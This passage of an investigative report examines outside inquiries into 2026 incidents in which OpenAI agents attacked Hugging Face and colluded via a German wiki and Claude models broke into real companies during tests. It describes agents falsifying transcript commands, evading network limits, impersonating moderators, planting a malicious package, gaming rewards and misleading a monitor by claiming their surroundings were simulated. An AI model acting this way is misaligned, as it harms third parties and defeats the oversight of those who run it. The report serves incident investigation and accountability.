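METR made a second estimate of how much the resets had erased. It first calculated that the agents had lost 7.5% of their running time on the board to resets, then judged that the share of activity lost was lower, around 3–4%, which fits the sample better. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the adjustment, so readers can't check it.

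Still, the check is good evidence that METR saw the vast majority of what the agents wrote to each other. It provides only weak evidence about rare acts by agents that seldom wrote to the others, which would matter most to an investigator worried about deliberate deception.

### Records that the agents falsified

Some of the transcripts were wrong as well as incomplete. Since the agents expected a grader to read their records, they looked for ways to fake them and found a way to appear to run one command while actually running another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case it found was an obvious small test. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The count is probably too low, because the search missed a record faked by the agent that had started the board.

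METR could not detect a forgery that erased all evidence of itself, but it argues that there is a wide gap between crude tests and such a forgery, and that it would have expected to find cases in between. It also saw many agents try to rewrite older entries in their transcripts and saw none succeed. This argument is sensible, but the agents' methods of faking commands got much better between July 9 and July 11, and METR's evidence stops on July 13.

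A similar doubt applies to the board, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that ran the package server. METR saw that agents tried and failed to delete or edit messages before July 13. It thinks later changes are unlikely, but it could not check because it had no transcripts from July 19.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the false outputs that METR found in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and neither report resolves the contradiction. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different set of logs, or perhaps OpenAI meant only the attempts to rewrite old entries. The two reports came out on the same day, METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, and METR's scope did not include checking OpenAI's claims.

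### Reading the evidence with AI

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process). If they averaged three million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about three billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about a century to read them all.

The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. They rated what they found, wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and picked out passages for the investigators to read themselves.

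This gave OpenAI another kind of control over access. Its cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis until it provided a version of the model without them. It also raised the limit on how much text the team could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The team's free use of OpenAI's models for this work was worth about $400,000. Without this computing power, the team would have learned far less, even with every transcript.

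Hugging Face had run into the same problem with filters. According to Elastic, a security software company, commercial AI services blocked Hugging Face's forensic requests, so it used its own analysis agents instead. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, so it did not need access to a model from the company whose agents had attacked it.

METR's AI readers made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The tools also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review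 the case, it suggested that the summary might have *overstated* the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no instance of the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have caught one. An investigator can check a quoted message against the original fairly easily, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much more vulnerable to unreliable analysis. It rests on searches that found little, and a careless or biased reader would also have found little. The investigators also did not have time to read much of the final analysis from three of the twelve searches, including the one for evasion of security checks.

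An obvious safeguard would have been to have another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts, although OpenAI would have had to let a rival's software process them. METR thinks that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

### Scope and editorial control

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI used its right to redact to limit the public version to thirty. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and figures such as the size of the agents' budgets. After the August 19 draft, it made two more rounds of redactions and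 comments, the second two days before publication.

The investigators say in their statement on redactions that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This assurance is useful because they saw what OpenAI removed. But it covers only the conclusions they reached, so it can't make up for questions they had agreed not to ask.

The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, METR admits that they were aware their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. The admission is unusually candid, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been different. Refusing a fee did not remove this pressure,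 because METR depends on companies for access whether or not they pay it.

Critics of the arrangement have an even stronger case about its scope. METR's own framework called for investigators to ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement left out all three questions. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigation therefore left out most of what one would need to know to judge the company's responsibility.

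OpenAI's technical report shows how much the omissions mattered. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the package server since May 12, during training, and around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the notes and getting forbidden access to the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the server out. Staff then discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and let the hacking tests resume on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

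An air accident investigator would want to interview whoever gave the advice on June 27. That date fell within the period METR investigated, but the seven questions did not cover OpenAI's response. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical step between June 26 and July 6.

They reply that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while the company is still working out what happened. They praise OpenAI's researchers for being forthcoming and for sharing more data when asked, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. This reply has some merit. OpenAI extended a two-day visit to six days without any legal obligation to METR, and three people who had trouble answering seven questions in that time could hardly have investigated the company's training and management as well. But lack of time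 is a reason for a bigger team or a longer investigation, and doesn't explain why the company's own conduct had to be off limits.

### OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's

OpenAI's report is the only detailed source on how training contributed. The company used AI to review millions of training and test runs and found that agents had become more likely to probe forbidden parts of their environment during at least one of the main model's training runs. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no control for setting it. The agent gave itself full administrator rights, changed the time, and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI also found that the agents' unauthorised sharing of information became more serious as training went on. It believes this grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

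The explanation is plausible, and it doesn't flatter OpenAI, since it means the company's own training rewarded the habits that led to the attack. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But METR could not check any of this, because the training runs were outside its scope and OpenAI had blocked access to the main model, even for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was working as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers, not as an investigator who publishes separately.

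Some of OpenAI's more reassuring claims most need checking. It says that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its commercial products cut models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100, but it does not name the models it tested. It also says its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, and one would expect it to do well on the case that prompted the expansion.

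Hugging Face had its own evidence and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish it. It released a technical timeline on July 27, a month before OpenAI's report. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the timeline extremely detailed and noted that everyone was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agent had escaped. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters, according to passages quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The actions came from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agents had used, which Hugging Face matched with records from its own platform. They spanned about four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13.

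The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 7,677 of the actions on July 11, far more than on any other day. METR's count of messages on the board also peaks that day. METR's transcripts and Hugging Face's account both show that the agents lost access on July 13. These matches are the best outside support for the basic accuracy of the records OpenAI gave METR, because OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's logs. They can't confirm details that Hugging Face had no way of seeing.

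Those details included nearly everything about the agents' organisation and motives. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", while METR counted about 700. Hugging Face inferred that the purpose was to get test solutions, a natural conclusion since it could see which files the intruder went after but didn't have the agents' messages or reasoning. It didn't know whose agents they were until OpenAI got in touch on July 20.

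## Anthropic's test intrusions: the company's own search and METR's investigation

Anthropic's Claude models broke into several organisations during tests in 2026, but attracted much less notice than the OpenAI agents that Hugging Face caught in its systems. Hugging Face had its own logs of that attack. Anthropic found its models' intrusions only by searching old transcripts, and two of the victims did not know about them until the company told them. Almost everything the public knows about these cases therefore depends on how well Anthropic searched its records and how fairly it interpreted what it found.

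### Three intrusions, then a fourth

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that should have kept it offline. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and identified three intrusions the next day. The company tried to contact the victims on July 27, reached two of the three, and told the public on July 30. By then it had reviewed 141,006 test runs.

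In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and bring back a flag. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that company instead. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

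Claude Mythos 5 put in the most effort. It had read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a software package that did not yet exist, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It spent most of the session trying to register an account. It looked for a phone number to sign up for email, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, and finally found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's security software removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked its credentials, and Claude used those credentials to get into the company's live database.

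On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally knocked its target off the network, which made the task impossible. It tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times over the rest of the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information.

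The July review had missed this case because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company had used AI agents to search for these runs, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, so preparing for the outside investigation improved the record before the investigation began. Anthropic had reported checking 141,006 runs, but readers could not tell from that figure how many it should have checked.

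### What a search of 481 million transcripts can rule out

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, along with training exercises, the logs of helper agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

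A staged search like this is good at finding more cases of the kind Anthropic already knew about. The known runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and a model that spends hours attacking a company's website will write the site's address over and over, so the initial scan could hardly miss such an attack. These records are therefore unlikely to contain another long, undisguised attack on an outside company.

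The funnel is much worse at finding other kinds of trouble. No person or AI model read the other 472 million transcripts for their meaning, and an agent that misused Anthropic's own internal systems might never have written a public address. OpenAI's agents spent weeks leaving each other notes on an internal package server before they attacked Hugging Face, and a search for public addresses could easily have missed many of those notes.

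The search relied on Claude to judge the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and AI reviewers tend to accept the claims in what they read, as METR had learned at OpenAI. Anthropic found the same problem in one of its own monitoring systems, which also runs on Claude. When staff showed it the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When staff removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

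The main evidence that the big search worked is that it found all four known incidents. This is a very small test. Suppose that the search catches only 70% of serious incidents, and that its success with one has no bearing on its success with another. The chance of its finding all four would still be

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24,

or about one in four. Even a search that catches only half of them would find all four about 6% of the time. The true position is probably somewhat worse than this, since all four incidents happened in one partner's tests, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it set up the search.

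Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts wouldn't settle the matter either. If people read 3,000 of them and found no incident, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one, but that could still mean up to about 472,000 of the 472 million transcripts. Random samples work well for common failures, but investigators need a targeted search for events as rare as these. They could test the search by planting realistic fake incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

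Anthropic's claim also leaves room for other cases. It searched "many" tests unrelated to hacking, not all of them, and "similar or worse severity" does not exclude milder cases. Anthropic had already disclosed on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that models in its internal tests had used various gaps in their isolation, though without compromising anything outside. Other organisations also test Claude. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

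Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. That helps explain why a January break-in went undetected until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out how expensive it is to find such incidents, which a company has to report only once it knows about them.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

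In July Anthropic called the intrusions "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) By Anthropic's account, Claude had attacked real companies because it believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were part of the simulation. Anthropic also noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped, and found this somewhat encouraging.

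By August 31 Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and two faults in the models, which in September it called biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and a reckless model keeps trying to finish its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also withdrew part of the July account, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

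If a model has made an honest mistake, a simple technical block may be enough to prevent a repeat. But as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains, a model that is deliberately subverting its limits will find a way around it, so the developer needs something stronger and more expensive.

The transcripts of the first three intrusions were the same in September as in July. In July Anthropic had quoted Mythos 5 writing that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and had described how the model then convinced itself that the internet was not real. Most of the new evidence came from rerunning the models. Staff could stop a transcript at any action, edit the model's context, and let the model continue from there many times.

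In one experiment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to the PyPI plan. In about 11% of reruns with the original evidence, the model wrote that its target might be real, and this rose to 88% when researchers added signs of a genuine system. Yet the model acted outside the test in about 45% of reruns either way. Only a blunt statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. These results are hard to reconcile with the July account, because if a false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

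Another of Anthropic's results is weaker than it looks. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised real systems in only about 1% of its actions. But the researchers asked the copies a direct question, whereas the 1% counts only remarks that the model volunteered. The copies also didn't see any of the earlier context, including Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access.

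Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. In reruns, it acted against the company 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A clearer prompt might well have prevented this intrusion, so the July explanation was not entirely wrong.

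The reruns also cast doubt on July's encouraging sign. The research model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause in its training, but it now thinks it was a mistake to leave out exercises in which the only way to earn a reward was to accept that a task was impossible. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these exercises and one without. The version with them did slightly better on alignment tests, but employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. At the time, Anthropic had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. It now thinks they were not particularly responsible for the laziness.

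This account is more believable because it is unflattering to Anthropic. But Anthropic designed the experiments, ran them on its own models and relied heavily on AI graders whose work its staff could not fully check. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about basic questions, such as what it means for a model to hold a belief. Its more reassuring conclusions deserve the most suspicion, because it sells the models. For example, in a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The newer model did so only after writing that its environment was simulated. It was right, so it is hard to know how it would behave on the real internet.

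### What a full investigation would ask

Two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, METR published its framework for outside investigations, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a way a model tends to behave. The Decoder gives a fairly full account of the questions METR wants investigators to answer.

Some of the questions are about what happened. Which models took part, in what conditions, and with what safeguards? How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident? Did it try to deceive people, and did copies of the model collude? Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances?

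The remaining questions concern root causes. Investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the causes.

METR wants investigators to have several kinds of access to answer these questions, and Anthropic's work on its own incidents helps show how useful each is. Anthropic could tell from the transcripts what the models did and in what order, but the transcripts alone also supported the mistaken July explanation. Anthropic corrected that explanation mainly by running the models. At OpenAI, METR had plenty of transcripts but could not run the main model, so it could not do similar experiments on the motives that the agents wrote down.

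Investigators can search training data to find out whether a model behaved similarly before the incident. METR suggests running AI classifiers over the data. Anthropic did this and found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by saying that the website or application was fake. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because this was "a sandbox anyway". The model was in fact in a sandbox during training, but the same reasoning could cause harm in a test with an open internet connection. The behaviour became rarer during training, so the training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

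For an even deeper inquiry, METR recommends retraining experiments, in which investigators remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model differs. Anthropic ran a similar experiment, but added data instead. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of the exercises that teach a model to respect limits. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The retrained model had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the finished Mythos 5. An outside group could hardly do this by itself, because it would need the developer's training software and a lot of computing power.

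Interviews are most useful for understanding the company's decisions. Anthropic says that when it chose between the two versions of Mythos 5, the difference in their alignment scores was within the range it had seen between earlier training runs. Investigators would want to ask the people who ran the alignment tests whether anyone had disagreed.

METR thinks independent researchers should lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower initial one could give the public and other affected parties the basic facts sooner. Its framework also covers how to share the findings.

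METR's questions are mostly about the model and its training. Ezell and colleagues had proposed a wider framework in 2025. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three types:

- System factors, such as dangerous material in the training data.
- Contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads.
- Cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a user's request.

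To test these possibilities, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend what companies should put in an incident report and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who request it.

January's intrusion illustrates why investigators need the wider list. They would learn from the model's written reasoning that it assumed nearly everything it found belonged to the exercise. They would also need to know how the test software worked to understand why the run continued after the model tried to quit. The broken command is much easier to fix than the model's assumptions.

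However, the framework can't determine which cause deserves the most weight. Anthropic first emphasized the context, meaning the open connection and the false instruction, and later gave more weight to cognitive errors. Both sets of causes were real, and Anthropic had mentioned some of the models' bad conduct in July. The company changed its mind about how much to blame the models, and a checklist of causes would not have prevented the original mistake.

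### The terms Anthropic gave METR

In July Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. By September 9 the two had signed an eight-week agreement, which they can extend if both agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

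| | OpenAI: the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: the four intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned; six in the end, over three visits | Eight weeks, extendable by agreement |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | No list in the announcement |
| Dates | June 26 to July 13, 2026 | Includes transcripts from outside the incident dates |
| Staff | In-depth interviews with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
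| Running the models | No access to the main model | Part of the July plan; not mentioned in September's summary |
| The company's own response | Out of scope | Not stated |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR could say whether this mattered | Not stated |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models | Not stated |
| Outcome | Report on August 26, 2026 | No report on METR's list by November 23, 2026 |

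Anthropic's terms look clearly better on time and on the dates covered. At OpenAI, the investigators saw almost nothing from before the week of the attack. METR can use transcripts from other periods to check whether Claude had behaved similarly before and whether Anthropic's searches missed anything. The two cases probably don't differ much on payment, since METR says its standard policy is to take no money for such assessments.

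But the table compares an investigation that METR has finished and described, including its problems, with one that only Anthropic has described. "Wide-ranging access" could mean many things. Anthropic also doesn't mention redaction, which matters given how much of the agents' raw reasoning OpenAI held back. Anthropic has been more open in publishing the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which lets outsiders check its reading of the case that worries it most, although they would need the model itself to repeat the reruns.

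Irregular built the tests, and its misunderstanding with Anthropic left the connection open. Irregular is carrying out its own investigation. Anthropic can allow its own employees to talk to METR, but it has no such authority over Irregular's employees. The NTSB, by contrast, can subpoena both an airline and its contractor if a misunderstanding between them causes a crash.

Anthropic made changes without waiting for METR. By the end of August it had built a monitor that blocks a model's action and ends the task when the model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It had also asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is possible. Prompts should now set limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a description of the environment may turn out to be false. These measures are sensible.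 METR's framework would have outside investigators check whether they deal with the causes, but none has yet published such a check for these intrusions.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported on October 5 that METR was investigating. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on November 4. On November 5, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* says this was separate from the inquiry into the intrusions. The delay may just mean that METR and Anthropic extended the agreement, and a longer investigation could well be better. For now, Anthropic is still the only source for most of the facts about the four intrusions and for the corrections to its earlier account.

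## The German wiki incident: investigation without the developer's cooperation

The public knows about Anthropic's four intrusions because Anthropic disclosed them. OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board in May and June 2026. Four researchers with no access to OpenAI's files found the messages in late August by guessing where such agents might go.

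The four researchers were Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. According to Cadena 3's *Un nuevo grupo de agentes de OpenAI accedió a internet*, they thought about what the agents would need and had a language model suggest likely meeting places. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, identifies the model as Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the Hugging Face attack. On September 4 the researchers published their findings on collusion.wiki as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, along with the data, and Reuters reported the story.

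### What the wiki's history contains

DSE Wiki is a site for programmers that is about 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade. The researchers counted about 17,000 edits that appeared to come from agents. A moderator had since deleted pages, but the researchers could rebuild most of them because the wiki's software stores every edit longer than 64 characters.

The agents were doing timed research tasks, usually a series of five questions about public statistics. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, waited 43 minutes without knowing the next one, and then had about a minute to answer it. Many agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent that learned the next question in advance could therefore spend the waiting time finding the answer.

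OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it. Programs normally fetch a web page with a "GET" request, which by convention changes nothing on the site. But as Mowshowitz explains, sites don't have to follow this convention, and DSE Wiki accepted edits sent as GET requests.

The agents first managed to write to the wiki on May 24, and for about three weeks they mostly posted useful links. On June 16 they began addressing each other directly, and they made around 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They pooled answers and tried to work out how the test's random number generator chose questions. On June 20 one agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it had worked.

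The moderator took the pages for spam. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* describes a five-day struggle in which the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Nine times, the agents replaced the front page with their own links and the moderator restored it. One agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name started with "ZZZ". Other agents impersonated the site's moderators.

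### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

About half of the usernames referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". That is weak evidence, because anyone can choose any username. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily but that any business can rent.

The page requests were better evidence than the usernames. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from the tool in June. A prankster could easily have faked the usernames, but would have had to get ChatGPT to make hundreds of thousands of requests to fake this pattern.

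A customer could still have been running OpenAI's models, though the researchers thought this unlikely. The agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which would have been expensive for an outsider, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what they tried, such as planting malicious code in the wiki's pages. The researchers also could not find the tasks in any public test.

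The wiki publicly logs the internet addresses of its visitors. Visitors from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI began viewing the agents' pages on June 21, browsing as a person would. The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because the visitors using them behaved very similarly. The agents stopped on June 22, apart from a few edits in early July. The moderator's deletions probably weren't the reason, since the agents had been creating pages four times as fast as the moderator deleted them. The researchers infer that OpenAI stepped in, though the agents' tasks may have ended that day.

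Even the visits were consistent with the activity of a customer whom OpenAI had just cut off. OpenAI removed most of the doubt on September 5, when it said that "our agents" had written to several internet sites.

### What OpenAI knew and what it told others

Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that the company also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. According to the same article, OpenAI disputed the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, that the agents had attempted a hack.

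The next day OpenAI explained its silence in a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full. OpenAI said it had regarded the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared. It added that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that did not look like a traditional security incident, and that it needed to expand its own disclosure practices.

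This explanation is partly fair, since OpenAI had published earlier examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways. But the wiki case contained important new information. The wiki agents had an ordinary research task, unlike the Hugging Face agents, which were taking a hacking test. Mowshowitz argues that the wiki case shows a harmless assignment can lead to the same kind of collusion. The wiki agents had also left a stranger with weeks of cleanup.

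The statement did not give the date OpenAI learned of the activity. Reuters asked what the company had known and why it had waited, and received no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The visitor logs suggest some employees knew on June 21. Both accounts could be true if the staff running the tests saw the wiki in June and executives heard about it later.

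Four sources also told Reuters that people who tried to widen OpenAI's internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers, according to a summary of the story by The Insider, a Russian news outlet. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation, and nobody can determine from the wiki's edit history which account is true.

The omission affected the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had set June 26 as the start of the period METR examined because of events on its package server. The agents had all but abandoned the wiki four days earlier, so METR had no occasion to look at it, and neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions it. Mowshowitz calls this a cover-up, and argues that OpenAI's August 31 reply to Congress also left out the wiki although one of the questions clearly covered it. The omissions are documented, but proving that OpenAI meant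 to deceive anyone would require internal messages.

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. Publicity in late June might have led to stricter isolation before the attack began on July 9. But OpenAI already had its own warnings, and on June 27 its staff let the hacking test continue despite one of them. Another warning might not have changed that decision unless it had brought outside pressure.

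On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. At the same time, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

### Where the public evidence runs out

| Question | What public evidence supports | Company records that would help most |
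|---|---|---|
| Did agents use the wiki to share answers? | Yes, almost certainly | None needed |
| Who ran them? | OpenAI; very likely from the traces, then acknowledged | Records of who launched the runs |
| Which models were they? | OpenAI's, but the traces identify no version | Records of the model used in each run |
| Why did they do it? | Probably to do better on timed tasks | Instructions, written reasoning and reward records |
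| Did OpenAI stop them? | Probably | Internal messages from June 21 and 22 |
| Did it happen elsewhere? | Yes, but nobody knows on how many sites | Complete logs of the agents' internet traffic |

The answer about motive is less certain than it looks. Hugging Face had detailed logs of the attack on it but still got the agents' motive wrong, as METR found once it could read their reasoning. The wiki researchers had better evidence because they could read the agents' messages to each other, but they could not read the reasoning an agent wrote before posting. An agent that shared a way around the network restrictions may have known that OpenAI forbade this, or may have seen the restrictions as just another technical obstacle.

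The researchers also could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or a test. If the agents were cheating on a test, the main damage was a misleading score. In training, OpenAI may have been rewarding them for answers they had copied, which could have made later models more likely to copy. Someone with the training records could probably find out quickly.

### The search for other sites

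Within hours of the report, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) noted hints that the agents had used many other wikis. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* describes six independent investigations that Reuters reviewed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI identified 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group found credible evidence on 23. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found related material on at least 10.

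They connected the sites by looking for the same unusual text in different places. DeGraff found that agents had written the address of one US government web page ten different ways on a Massachusetts teacher's chemistry wiki. According to Inc. Russia, the same address appeared at the University of Toronto's link-shortening service, where agents had stored data in the public statistics on who clicked each link. On a Polish text-sharing site, DeGraff found almost 120 messages about collecting cancer statistics from Iowa, most from June 16, the day the German wiki became busy. Such a coincidence is hard to explain unless the agents belonged to the same group.

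Counts from separate searches can help estimate how many sites remain undiscovered. Suppose that 9 of Yoon's 18 sites were also among the 23 that Von Arx's group found. The larger search would then have caught half of Yoon's sites, and if it caught half of all the sites, the total would be about

18 × 23 / 9 = 46.

If all 18 were among the 23, the estimate would be only 23. Either figure would probably be too low, because both searches started from the same published messages and would tend to find the same conspicuous sites.

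Later discoveries also extended the period. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents had used a web security service to get around their internet restrictions since at least March 6. The agents also tried to hack three public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The paper linked only some of this activity to the groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that Wikimedia discovered this itself and that no hack succeeded.

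### Objections to investigating from outside

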